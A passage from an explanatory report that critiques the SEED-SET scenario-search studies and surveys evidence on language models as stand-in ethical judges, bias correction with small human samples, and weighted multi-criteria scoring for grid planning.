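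One of the simpler methods used a single Gaussian process, with no separate outcome model. On the 5-bus grid, it did better than random search and came fairly close to SEED-SET. On the 30-bus grid, which had four times as many settings, it could not find good plans, and SEED-SET's lead was much larger. In the routing study, it got stuck on scenarios that were better than similar ones but not the best available. These results support using two models, especially when a scenario has many settings.

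Two other methods, adapted from the work of Keswani and colleagues, learn a boundary between the pairs in which the judge picks the first outcome and those in which it picks the second. Both failed on both grids. But the methods are designed to predict a judge's answers, as Parashar and colleagues acknowledge, and the preference score does not measure that. One of them also needs a utility formula, and the researchers gave it the preference score. A weight balances exploring against maximising that formula. At a weight of 0 the method found good scenarios quickly, presumably because it was maximising the same score used to evaluate it. The published results are for a weight of 0.3.

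The fire study's coverage figure is based on the standard deviation of the settings that a search has tried, which is a poor measure of coverage. For a setting that runs from 0 to 1, trying values evenly across the range gives a standard deviation of 0.29. Trying only 0 and 1, half the time each, gives 0.5, despite testing nothing in between. Random search already spreads its tests evenly, so a method can beat it on this measure only by testing more values near the extremes. Also, 21 of the 30 settings have no effect on any outcome. If the measure includes them, as its formula suggests, most of the figure reflects differences in settings that have no effect.

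Parashar and colleagues also removed parts of SEED-SET's selection rule in the fire study. Without expected utility, the search had clearly lower preference scores. With expected utility alone, it did almost as well as with the full rule. This is to be expected, because the score rewards preferred outcomes and the information parts of the rule don't target them. The information parts mattered more in Li and colleagues' energy task, which has the same four kinds of outcome as the grid study.

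The last comparison was with four versions of the staged method by Lin and colleagues. These combine two rules for choosing the next test. One selects the pair whose better member should have the highest utility, and the other selects for improvement on the best result so far.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| First rule, then the second from halfway | Started well but lost ground after the switch |
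| Second rule, then the first from halfway | Finished better, but below SEED-SET |
| First rule throughout, with a new draw from the outcome model each time | Better than either version that switches, but below SEED-SET |
| Separate questions about preferences, second rule for experiments, both models refitted after each step | Followed a similar course to SEED-SET but levelled off lower |

All four versions have an outcome model and a preference model, so this comparison tests whether a single selection rule is better than separate stages. Parashar and colleagues ran it only on the 5-bus grid, where even the single Gaussian process performed nearly as well as SEED-SET. On the 30-bus grid, the methods that SEED-SET beat by a large margin had no separate outcome model, so a staged method with both models might have achieved much of the same gain.

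None of these measures gives the fitted models' accuracy on scenarios the search did not choose, which would be the most useful figure for a tester who wants to know how a system behaves in general.

### What the searches looked for

In the grid study, the settings being searched are the plan for where the equipment goes, and the simulation computes the results of each plan. In the four-plan example, this would mean looking for the best of plans A to D, whereas a tester wants to know which plans the planner proposes in a mild winter and which in a severe one. The paper's appendix gives the goal as finding "high-utility" configurations, which is a design problem. The study contains no AI planner whose choices could turn out to be unfair.

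Once the preference model has learned which outcomes a judge accepts more readily, a tester can use it to evaluate a planner's proposals. The grid study did not do this. MIT News gives the example of plans that favour richer areas at times of peak demand. To find such plans, a tester would have to keep the planner fixed, vary the demand and record outages by income. The study did not include demand in its settings or income in its outcomes.

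The fire study is closer to a test, because the drone makes decisions and the search looks for scenarios that make them harder. However, the drone flew the same circular path in every scenario, and in the three that the paper illustrates, the museum was never in its field of view. The spread factor depends only on the distances between buildings, so the search could raise the preference score by crowding them together, whatever the drone did. Chemical damage does depend on the drone's decisions, but the score doesn't include fire damage. A drone that sprays a petrol station to prevent an explosion can get the same score as one that sprays for no reason.

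Routing has a similar problem. A longer trip passes more points, so exposure and length both tend to rise with the distance between start and destination. A search can score well by choosing trips across the whole map, which would be long with any planner.

### Scoring against a rule the testers wrote

In their conference slides, Parashar and colleagues describe the criteria as "unknown", but the slide on the grid study gives the criterion as low cost and high priority. The judge also received a threshold of 0.5 and an instruction to ignore voltage fairness and resilience. The studies therefore show that SEED-SET can use a series of "1" and "2" answers to recover a rule the testers already know, but not that it can find a criterion nobody can write down. A tester with a formula such as priority minus half of cost could search for high values directly, without the judge.

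The formula does not quite match the instruction, either. Suppose one plan has a priority of 2.0 and a cost of 3, and another has a priority of 1.4 and a cost of 1. The instruction favours the first plan because the priorities differ by 0.6, but the formula favours the second, with a preference score of 0.9 against 0.5. If instead the first plan has a priority of 1.4 and a cost of 1.5, and the second has 1.0 for both, the instruction favours the second plan because it costs less, but the formula favours the first, by 0.65 to 0.5. A search that followed the judge perfectly could therefore lose points under the formula.

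Parashar and colleagues checked the formula with TrueSkill, a system for rating video game players. They treated a sample of the outcomes from each run as players and had the judge decide a match between each pair. A sample of 50 requires 1,225 comparisons. On both grids, the ratings followed roughly the same trends as the preference scores.

This check does not assume that the judge's preferences follow a particular formula, so it is good evidence that the trend in the scores is real. But the same language model decided the matches under the same instruction, so the agreement shows only that the formula roughly fits the judge's preferences, not whether those preferences reflect what anyone thinks is ethical. Parashar and colleagues also warn that ratings are not directly comparable between methods or runs, so the size of SEED-SET's lead cannot be confirmed from them.

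### A cycle in the grid rule

The grid instruction has a flaw that Parashar and colleagues do not discuss. The derivation below is not from their paper, and its three plans are invented.

| Plan | Priority | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 10 |
| Q | 1.4 | 20 |
| R | 1.8 | 30 |

P and Q differ in priority by 0.4, which is within the threshold, so the judge should prefer P because it is cheaper. For the same reason, the judge should prefer Q to R. But P and R differ by 0.8, which exceeds the threshold, so the judge should prefer R for its higher priority. These preferences form a cycle, so no latent utility function *u* can satisfy all three. The first two require *u*(P) > *u*(Q) and *u*(Q) > *u*(R), which imply *u*(P) > *u*(R), but the third requires *u*(R) > *u*(P).

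Plans A, B and C in the four-plan example form the same kind of cycle if a judge prefers fewer rural outage hours but takes the cheaper plan when two plans differ by eight hours or less. This judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

If a judge who applies the rule without error compares each pair of P, Q and R once, every plan wins once and loses once. The probit model fits these answers best by giving all three plans the same utility, so it predicts an even chance for each comparison, as if the judge were guessing. TrueSkill's ratings could not reveal the problem, because TrueSkill also gives each player a single number.

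*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969), a psychology paper, gives an example of such a rule. An employer prefers the more intelligent of two applicants, but if their IQs differ by no more than three points, the employer takes the more experienced one. Tversky also tested whether people behave like this, using gambles that ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Each step raised the chance by 1 in 24 and cut the prize by 25 cents.

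Eight students, chosen from 18 because their first answers suggested a cycle, compared each pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. Six had cycles in the predicted direction, five of which were statistically significant. One student chose the larger prize in 75 to 85 percent of comparisons between neighbouring gambles, but in only 15 percent of those between the two extremes. When Tversky explained the idea of a cycle, the students were almost certain that their own preferences had none.

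Such cycles may be rare in the general population. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) report in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* that Tversky's conclusion remained controversial because of the statistical analysis behind it. In four later studies, Birnbaum (2010) found that very few people had the cycles that a related threshold rule predicts, and that most people combine the attributes of an option instead of considering them one at a time. Residents asked about the grid might therefore have no such cycle, even though a language model judging on their behalf will have one if it follows the instruction exactly.

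How much the cycle matters depends on the plans and on what the tester wants to know. The rule selects the cheapest plan if all the plans are within 0.5 of each other in priority, and the highest-priority plan if every two differ by more than 0.5. Cycles arise between these two cases, when priority and cost rise together in small steps. That is probably common on a grid, because more equipment improves priority but always costs more, as noted in the walkthrough.

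This problem matters to a tester who wants the best plan, because no plan is best. When the judge compares two plans and then compares the winner with the third, the result depends on which pair comes first. R wins if the judge starts with P and Q, P wins if it starts with Q and R, and Q wins if it starts with P and R. A tester who only wants to learn that the judge favors high priority and low cost can ignore the problem.

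The threshold of 0.5 may also be too large. In one place, the paper describes priority as the share of power delivered to high-priority buses. If that is the measure, and plans are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two plans will be within 0.5 of each other three times out of four. Cost would then decide most comparisons, even though the instruction gives priority "greater importance".

Fixed bands would remove the cycle. Suppose priorities from 1.0 up to 1.5 count as equal, and so do priorities from 1.5 up to 2.0. R then comes first because it is in the higher band, and P comes before Q because it costs less. The disadvantage is that a tiny difference in priority across the 1.5 boundary outweighs any difference in cost.

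### Planted rules and real users

Real ethical criteria come with no known correct answers, so researchers have to test a method on a known, or *planted*, rule to see whether it works. Keswani and colleagues did this with their simulated judges. A method that cannot recover a simple rule from consistent answers is unlikely to cope with residents who are unsure what they think. SEED-SET passed this first check with as many as 40 settings. When Parashar and colleagues described a stakeholder who cared mainly about low cost, the best plan had low cost and low priority, as it should have.

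Li and colleagues later used a cleaner design. They hid a preference from the search and used it both to answer the comparisons and to score the results. In the SEED-SET studies, the instruction, the language model's interpretation of it and the scoring formula may differ, so a low score could mean either that the search failed or that the formula did not match the model's judgments.

Harder planted rules would also make the check more convincing. All three of SEED-SET's preference scores are weighted sums, which cannot express the thresholds that some people use. A tester could plant a limit of ten outage hours, a criterion that changes halfway through the test, or one that depends on a fact missing from the outcome vector. The last two would show how much the results worsen when SEED-SET's assumptions are violated.

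Even a perfect result on planted rules would not show that the method helps people judge a real system. The SEED-SET paper involved no research with human subjects, although it includes a comparison with existing data on travel choices. MIT News reported that the researchers still needed a user study to find out whether the scenarios help with real decisions. No such study appears to have followed by December 2026. In June 2026, the project page of Parashar and colleagues still listed the code as "To be released soon", which made it harder for others to run a user study. Such a study could give one group of grid operators the scenarios that SEED-SET selects and another group the same number of random ones, then count how many of a planner's known faults each group finds.

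## Using language models as stand-ins for human judges

People compare outcomes slowly. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 20 graduate-level researchers took an average of 7.3 minutes to compare two chatbot answers, or 10.4 minutes if the answers were similar in quality. At 7.3 minutes each, the 1,225 comparisons behind one set of TrueSkill ratings would take a person about 149 hours. Two short lists of numbers take less time to compare than two long answers, but anyone would tire well before finishing 1,225 comparisons.

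Parashar and colleagues add that unbiased experts are hard to find in little-studied fields. This is a weaker reason for using a language model, because models have biases too.

### Putting a group's values into a prompt

The prompts in SEED-SET describe the task, give the two outcome vectors, explain what each number means, and then state a criterion in ordinary language. Only the criterion expresses anyone's values. For the rural district, it might be "prefer the plan with fewer rural outage hours, and the cheaper plan if the hours are equal".

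A prompt can also describe the priorities of several groups. In another test on the 30-bus grid, Parashar and colleagues listed what four stakeholders cared about and asked the model for a fair compromise. The policymaker and the community advocate cared about voltage fairness and priority, the utility operator about resilience and cost, and the market operator only about cost. When they deleted cost from the utility operator's list, the search moved to plans with higher costs and better coverage of underserved areas.

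The model therefore responded to lists that the researchers had written without asking any real operator or advocate. The instruction to compromise fairly also leaves the hardest ethical question, what counts as fair, to the model.

### Applying a rule or predicting a judgement

A language-model judge can apply a written rule, or predict what people would say when nobody has written one. If the rule is to prefer fewer outage hours and then lower cost, a program can check whether the model applied it correctly. To check a prediction of what residents would find acceptable, the tester has to ask them.

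Parashar and colleagues repeated the fire study with different models, prompts and temperatures to test how much their results depend on the judge. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are. The table gives the average preference score over the last ten steps of the search, with its standard deviation.

| What varied | Preference score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (GPT-4o, temperature 0, original prompt) | 5.23 ± 0.56 |
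| Temperature (five values from 0 to 1) | 5.40 ± 0.58 |
| Prompt (three versions) | 5.26 ± 0.57 |
| Model (GPT-4o, o3 and o3-mini) | 5.37 ± 0.56 |

The differences are small compared with the spread of about 0.57, and Parashar and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to changes in the judge. But every version of the prompt told the model to favour a high spread factor and high chemical damage. One version cut the description of the fire to little more than "three numerical values" from a wildfire setting, and the scores hardly changed. The model evidently needed only to compare numbers as instructed, not to understand fires or ethics. Three competent models should agree on that task, so their agreement is little evidence that they would predict a fire chief's judgement correctly, or even that they would all make the same prediction.

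Models are much less stable without a stated rule. Feng and colleagues had models compare chatbot answers in both orders and checked whether their preferences were consistent. On difficult pairs, even the best models they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of cases. Having a model write its own criteria before judging reduced contradictions between the two orders by 16 percent, but a model that does this may consistently apply the wrong criteria.

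### The travel-choice comparison

Parashar and colleagues compared the model's judgments with real human choices in one case, using data on how people travelled between Sydney and Melbourne. The prompt contained details of 12 randomly chosen people instead of a rule, and the model had to choose which of two simulated travellers was more likely to prefer flying. The researchers then compared the scenarios the model preferred with the real data on air travel.

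| Average | Real data | Scenarios the model preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 124.8 | 115.3 |
| Waiting time | 46.5 | 86.9 |
| Vehicle cost | 97.6 | 135.2 |
| Overall cost, including time | 113.6 | 152.7 |
| Household income | 41.7 | 63.3 |
| Party size | 1.57 | 1.53 |

Travel time and party size are close to the real data, but the average wait is 87 percent longer. Parashar and colleagues attribute this to their simulator, which produced long waits much more often than they occur in reality. They also say they did not adjust the simulator for the skewed distribution of real incomes.

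If they are right, the comparison tests the simulator more than the judge. Long waits should put people off flying, so a search guided by a good judge should have moved towards shorter ones. Yet the average wait in the preferred scenarios is more than three standard deviations above the real average. Either the simulator rarely produced ordinary waits or the judge gave waiting too little weight, and the published figures are not enough to tell which. The search also looks for the people most likely to fly, who may well be richer than the average flyer. A tester could avoid both problems by showing the judge pairs of real travellers and counting how often it picks the one who flew.

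### Where models come close to human agreement

Some of the strongest results for language-model judges come from tasks with written criteria. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a model and trained annotators marked the same 3,864 items on medical checklists, and their labels agreed on 95.4 percent. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), where the task was to judge whether a chatbot's reply violated a particular rubric item, also measured agreement between people. The model agreed with individual annotators 86.7 percent of the time, and annotators agreed with each other 88.9 percent. The second figure comes from only 90 comparisons, so the difference could easily be chance.

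Researchers often report agreement between judges as *kappa*, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. *EUDAIMONIA* reports a kappa of 0.71 between the model and people, and 0.76 between people.

How closely a model agrees with human judges also depends on the form of the question. In *RECITE* (2026), experts and a model assessed revised eligibility criteria. When they scored revisions from 0 to 4, the kappa between model and experts was 0.69, within the range of 0.53 to 0.82 between experts. When they judged only whether a revision was acceptable, the kappa between model and experts fell to 0.29, with a standard deviation almost as large. A tester who asks whether plan B is acceptable is asking this second kind of question.

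Averaging scores from several judges can make language models look like better judges than any one of them is. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, found a correlation of 0.78 between the average of three models and the average of three people, compared with about 0.71 between two individual people. But the correlation between a single model and a single person was about 0.65.

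Agreement between models and people can also vary widely across qualities judged by the same method, so good agreement on one criterion doesn't guarantee it on another. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and models rated 300 samples of chatbot behaviour. The correlation between their ratings was 0.60 for how guarded the chatbot was but only 0.14 for how deferential it was.

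### The same verdict on different grounds

The evidence closest to ethical testing comes from *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, August 2026). The study used 500 short cases from ETHICS, a public collection of moral questions, with 100 from each of five areas: everyday wrongs, duties and excuses, justice, overall welfare, and character. Seven language models and three people, drawn from a pool of five, judged each case. In the first three areas, people and models also chose their reasons from a fixed list.

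Three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the majority of the human judges in 88.3 to 88.9 percent of cases. Pairs of human judges agreed 88.1 percent of the time. These figures are not quite comparable, because a majority verdict varies less than one person's judgment. With three judges and two possible answers, 88.1 percent agreement between pairs means that the average judge sided with the majority about 94 percent of the time, partly because that judge's own vote counts towards it. Even so, the models did well without a formula to apply.

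The three commercial models matched the majority in 91 to 94 percent of the everyday cases but only 82 to 88 percent of the justice cases. Two of the four open models matched it in 73 percent of the justice cases, and another scored 50.5 percent on overall welfare, no better than chance.

People and models differed more in their reasons than in their verdicts. In one case, someone who ought to pay cash at a toll booth gives the excuse "No because I stole this car." Every person and model rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong. Across the cases about excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (38 percent), while the commercial models chose "morally wrong" 57 percent of the time. People cited keeping promises more often than any other principle in these cases (27 percent), and the models cited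 it far less. In the everyday cases, the commercial models cited respect more often than people did (26 versus 18 percent) and harm less often (35 versus 41 percent).

People also gave different reasons. The table shows how much two judges' reasons overlapped. Where judges could choose several principles, the figure is the number of principles that both chose divided by the number that at least one chose. Otherwise, it is the share of cases in which they chose the same reason.

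| Reason | Two people | Two commercial models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles in everyday cases | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Principles in cases about excuses | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| What is wrong with the excuse | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Reason in justice cases | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

A person and a model overlapped only slightly less than two people did. The models' high overlap with one another is more worrying. People's differences partly cancel out in a group, but if all the models share a bias, adding more of them does not remove it.

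A model that agrees with human judges for different reasons may disagree with them on new cases. Suppose the utility promised the district fewer than ten outage hours a year. Residents might reject plan B because its 12 hours break that promise, while a model might reject it because outages do harm. The model would probably rate a revised plan with 11 hours slightly higher, but the residents might find it just as unacceptable because it also breaks the promise.

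A tester can look for such differences by collecting reasons from both. SEED-SET's grid prompt required the model to justify every answer, although its fire prompt ruled out explanations. But Machidon and colleagues warn that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its verdict. Their study is also limited evidence about people in general, because its five human judges shared a broadly Central European background and the researchers selected the cases by hand. The models may also have seen the original ETHICS answers in training, though the researchers collected new human judgements.

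### What happens when the judge changes

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) compared eight models from two families as judges of the same chatbot answers, changing only the judge. The answers came from four data sets that people had already assessed. On a data set with deliberately misleading answers, accuracy rose from 46 percent for the smallest Qwen3 model to 68 percent for the largest. On two of the other data sets, the largest Qwen3 model did slightly worse than the smallest. In the other family, MiniMax, no version did reliably better or worse than the one before it, and no judge was best on every data set.

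A planner's score may change when its tester switches to a newer judge, even if the planner is no better or worse than before. The tester can check for this by having both judges assess the same old outcomes.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) describes three common biases in judges. *Position bias* is a preference for whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. *Verbosity bias* is a preference for longer answers regardless of quality, and *family bias* is a preference for answers from the judge's own family of models. Yang and colleagues found that stronger judges showed less position and verbosity bias, but still had some. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32 percent of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts and 12 to 15 percent of the MiniMax models' verdicts. Adding meaningless padding affected 55 percent of verdicts for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 13 percent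 for MiniMax.

For the grid, the tester should show the judge each pair of plans in both orders and treat contradictory answers as undecided. A bias toward longer answers matters little if the judge sees only numbers, but it could matter a lot if one plan comes with a longer description. If the planner and the judge are versions of the same model, there is a risk that the judge will favor that planner's plans.

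Taking a vote among several judges helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. The smallest Qwen3 model usually repeated its mistakes, so its accuracy on the misleading answers rose only from 46.3 percent with one vote to 47.5 percent with three and 48.2 percent with five. Yang and colleagues also tried juries of different models, which still did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

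### Correcting the model with a small human sample

A tester can estimate how often a planner fails even if the language model judging it is biased. Prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed for scientific data, uses a few human judgements to measure the judge's average error, then subtracts that error from the judge's estimate.

Suppose the tester runs the planner on 1,000 randomly drawn days, and a model calls 12 percent of the outcomes unacceptable. The usual 95 percent confidence interval is 10 to 14 percent, but it allows only for chance in the choice of days, not for the model's mistakes. The tester then draws another 100 days in the same way and asks both the model and a panel of residents to judge them. The model calls 10 percent of these outcomes unacceptable, and the residents call 18 percent unacceptable. The model's figure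 is 8 points too low, so the corrected estimate is

12% + (18% − 10%) = 20%.

In general, let *f* be 1 if the model calls an outcome unacceptable and 0 if not, and let *Y* be the same for people. With *N* outcomes that only the model judges and *n* that both judge,

estimate = average of *f* over the *N* outcomes + average of (*Y* − *f*) over the *n* outcomes.

On average, the model gives the same share of "unacceptable" verdicts in both samples, so its two shares cancel and leave the share from the human judges. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for yes-or-no judgements, the estimate is unbiased for samples of any size, however poor the model is.

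A poor model does make the estimate less certain, though. The 95 percent confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(variance of *f* / *N* + variance of (*Y* − *f*) / *n*).

The second term usually matters most because *n* is small, and it grows with the number of disagreements. The figures of 10 and 18 percent do not determine that number, so here are two possibilities:

| On the 100 days that both judged | Better model | Worse model |
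|---|---|---|
| Both say unacceptable | 9 | 5 |
| Only the model says unacceptable | 1 | 5 |
| Only the residents say unacceptable | 9 | 13 |
| Corrected estimate | 20% | 20% |
| 95% interval | 13.7 to 26.3% | 11.6 to 28.4% |
| Estimate from the residents alone | 18% | 18% |
| 95% interval | 10.5 to 25.5% | 10.5 to 25.5% |

The better model narrows the interval a little, but with the worse one the tester would do better to ignore the model. A refinement avoids having to choose between these extremes. It gives the model's information a weight *w*, so that the estimate becomes

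18% + *w* × (12% − 10%).

A weight of 1 gives the original correction, and a weight of 0 uses only the residents' answers. The best weight depends on how well the model's answers track the residents'. With roughly that weight, the 100 human judgements are worth about 155 in the first case and 108 in the second.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran simulations to find when this is worthwhile. Arawjo recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between the model's judgements and people's, and considers a model below 0.2 useless for this purpose. The two models in the example have 0.39 and 0.08. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human judgements for each system under comparison. The tester should adjust the model's prompt on other cases, since tuning it on the same ones would make the model look better than it is.

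The 100 days must be a random sample from the same source as the 1,000. Suppose the model is right about ordinary days but underestimates the failure rate in storms by 30 percentage points, and storms make up 5 percent of days. The tester should then add 5 percent of 30, or 1.5 points. If the residents instead judged 100 cases from a search for failures, and 80 of them were storms, the tester would add 24 points. The comparisons that SEED-SET selects are therefore unsuitable for calculating the correction. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work applying the method to AI evaluation assumes that earlier answers do not influence the choice of cases, although some newer versions relax this assumption.

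The correction applies to the average and cannot identify which of the 1,000 verdicts are wrong, so it would not help a search that uses each verdict to choose the next test. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* proposes a method that adjusts individual verdicts. It uses human judgements to correct the model's confidence within groups of cases, such as those where one answer is much longer, until that confidence matches how often people prefer the answer.

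### When agreement with people is weak evidence

Agreement can be high just because most cases are easy. In the example, a program that called every outcome acceptable would agree with the residents on 82 of the 100 days, as often as the worse model does. But kappa is 0 for the program, 0.26 for the worse model and 0.59 for the better one.

Even a high kappa does not rule out a bias that affects a comparison between systems. Arawjo demonstrated this with 860 student essays on four topics. Trained human raters had scored the topics about equally. The average score from six models had a kappa of 0.66 with the human scores in a random sample, which is conventionally called substantial. Yet the models scored one topic slightly too high and another slightly too low, and a standard test on their scores found a highly significant difference between topics (*p* = 0.0002). After a correction based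 on 30 human-scored essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (*p* = 0.31). In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, such false findings were most likely when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because little random error remained to hide a small bias. A tester comparing two planners could make the same mistake if the model favours one planner's style of solution.

A model's agreement with people also means little when people barely agree with each other or make up their answers on the spot. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators agreed almost perfectly on who would benefit from an action in a moral dilemma (kappa 0.92), but much less on what to do (0.32 to 0.36). A majority label would hide that disagreement. For emotional support, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell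 Us?*, found a correlation of about 0.40 between a model and people, and estimated the ceiling for human raters at about 0.45. The model is therefore close to a human level that is itself low.

Agreement between language models is no substitute for checking their labels against human judgments. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two leading models from different companies had a kappa of 0.60 with each other when labelling research outcomes in astronomy, while two people had a kappa of 0.17. Checking the models only against each other would have made the labels seem far more reliable than they were.

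Finally, how well a model's ratings match human ratings depends on which people the tester asks. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared one model's ratings of texts with those of three experts and five crowdworkers. The model's correlation with the experts was between 0.43 and 0.61, depending on the quality they were rating, but its correlation with the crowdworkers was never above 0.08. The crowdworkers had a different standard from the experts and were not answering at random, since each one's ratings had a correlation of more than 0.6 with the average of the others. If grid engineers and rural residents differ in the same way, a model that matches the engineers' judgements could be almost useless for predicting what the residents will accept.

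## Combining judgements, cost and reliability into one weighted score

A tester who knows how acceptable each plan is to the district still has to weigh that against the plan's cost and reliability. The usual method is to score each plan on every criterion, multiply the scores by weights and add them up. The total makes sense only under conditions that many published studies ignore.

### The additive value function

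With *n* criteria, the overall value of a plan *y* is

*V*(*y*) = *w*₁*v*₁(*y*) + *w*₂*v*₂(*y*) + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ(*y*).

Each *v* is the plan's score on one criterion, from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best. Each *w* is that criterion's weight, and the weights add up to 1.

Equal improvements on a criterion need not raise its score by equal amounts. *Multiattribute value elicitation* (Morton, 2017) describes a house buyer for whom a price cut from £220,000 to £180,000 is worth as much as a further cut to £120,000. For the grid, a tester could ask which cost divides the range from $70 million to $40 million into two equally valuable savings, and give that cost a score of 0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, the calculations here treat every million dollars saved as equally valuable. This gives plans A, B and C cost scores of 1, 0.4 and 0. Their acceptability scores are 0, 0.4 and 1.

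A weighted score can count cost twice. The judge in the four-plan example saw each plan's cost next to its outage hours, and may have marked plan C down for being expensive. A separate cost score would then penalise C again. The tester should hide the costs from the judge, or at least ask only how the plan treats the district. *The use of MCDA in HTA* (Marsh, Sculpher and colleagues, 2018) reports that this kind of overlap is common in health care. More than 40 percent of the scoring models for deciding which treatments to fund included cost-effectiveness alongside other criteria for cost and effect.

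### When adding scores is legitimate

Suppose a tester scores plans on cost, total outage hours, and how evenly the city and the rural district share the outages. Sharing them more evenly may be worth $5 million if there are 40 hours of outages a year. If there are only ten minutes, hardly anyone would pay that much for it. But a weighted sum gives even sharing the same number of points in both cases.

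This example violates a condition called *mutual preferential independence*. The condition holds if, whenever two options differ on only some of the criteria, the choice between them does not depend on the levels they share on the others. If a person's preferences over three or more criteria meet this condition and some technical assumptions, some additive value function ranks the options as the person does. A standard reference on this condition is a textbook whose manuscript is Raiffa and Keeney (1975), *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*.

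With only two criteria, the first condition requires little more than that cheaper is always better and fairer is always better, so a stronger condition is needed. Morton explains this condition, called the Reidemeister condition. In the grid example, suppose that someone starting from a $40 million plan would pay $5 million to cut rural outages from 20 hours to 16, and the same amount to cut them from 8 hours to 4. If they would pay $3 million for the first cut when starting from a $60 million plan, the second cut must also be worth $3 million to them. An additive function meets this condition because both cuts add the same amount to the total score, whatever the plan costs.

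Even these conditions guarantee only that the function ranks options correctly. Many methods of setting weights also use judgements of how much better one option is than another, which require further assumptions about the strength of preferences. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) finds that some published applications cite preferential independence to justify an additive function without mentioning those assumptions.

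The clearest examples of weighted scores violating ethical criteria come from health care. Many people think that severely ill patients deserve priority, so many scoring models give a treatment points for the severity of the disease. Morton (2016), in *Treacle and smallpox*, objects that a treatment then earns those points even if it does nothing. Venice treacle, a useless seventeenth-century remedy for plague, would score well because plague is so severe. A worked example in *Priority setting of health interventions* has this flaw. HIV treatment scores 70 points out of 100, of which 20 are for cost-effectiveness, 10 for severity and 40 for treating a disease of the poor. If the drugs did not work, they would lose the 20 points for cost-effectiveness but still score 50, more than the 48 for setting a simple fracture. In the model that Marsh and colleagues examine, a placebo that did as well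 as possible on everything except efficacy would score 0.914 out of 1.

*Incorporating MCDA into HTA* (Marsh, Thokala and colleagues, 2018) describes a model with this weakness that combined severity and effectiveness and helped Colombia choose 70 additions to its public health benefits in 2013.

*Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis for Assessment and Appraisal of Orphan Drugs* concedes that its model violates preferential independence and calls the requirement infeasible in health policy. A mild violation may do little harm when all the options are reasonable. But Morton replies that nobody should trust a rule in difficult cases if it gives absurd results in obvious ones.

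Morton suggests two remedies. One is to replace the dependent criteria with a single criterion that captures what people care about. For the grid, "outage hours in the worst-served district" could replace both total hours and equal sharing. The other is to multiply scores instead of adding them, so that a treatment with no effect scores zero no matter how severe the disease is.

Multiplying scores helps only if a score of zero means "none". Bouyssou and Pirlot point out in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* that an additive function can be rewritten as a product without changing the ranking. A product can also be rewritten as a sum if every score is above zero, because multiplying scores ranks options exactly as adding their logarithms does. The two methods can rank options differently when a score is zero. For a treatment's effect, zero means no effect, but plan A's acceptability of 0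 means only that no plan in the example is less acceptable. Multiplying would give plan A a total of zero even if its treatment of the district were quite good.

### A weight is an exchange rate

Suppose that the weights are 0.52 for cost and 0.48 for acceptability. Lowering the cost from $70 million to $40 million adds 0.52 to a plan's total, and raising acceptability from plan A's level to plan C's adds 0.48. The improvement in acceptability is therefore worth

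0.48 / 0.52 × $30 million ≈ $27.7 million.

Plan C provides this improvement for $30 million more than plan A, so plan A scores higher, 0.52 to 0.48. If the plans' costs differed by at most $3 million, the same two weights would make the same improvement worth only $2.8 million.

A weight therefore has no meaning apart from the range of its criterion. Morton calls questions such as "how important is this criterion relative to that criterion?" meaningless, although people readily answer them. Nobody can say whether money matters more than outages without knowing how much money and how many hours of outage. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a trade-off as the gain on one objective that makes up for a loss on another, and lists twelve mistakes people often make in setting one.

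Researchers often ask the meaningless question anyway. Marsh and colleagues report that half of the health-care models with a published weighting method did not account for the range of consequences. In the model with the placebo problem, participants weighed "major improvement in efficacy" against "substantial budget impact" without being told how much health or money either phrase meant.

Marsh and colleagues also argue for leaving cost out of the score. When a budget is fixed, the real cost of plan C is whatever else the extra $30 million could have achieved, and residents' or officials' willingness to pay may be a poor measure of that. On this view, the tester should score only the benefits, then ask whether the same money would produce more benefit elsewhere. This approach suits a utility that serves many districts from one budget, provided it can measure the alternatives on the same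 scale. The tester would still need weights for the benefits.

### How to ask for weights

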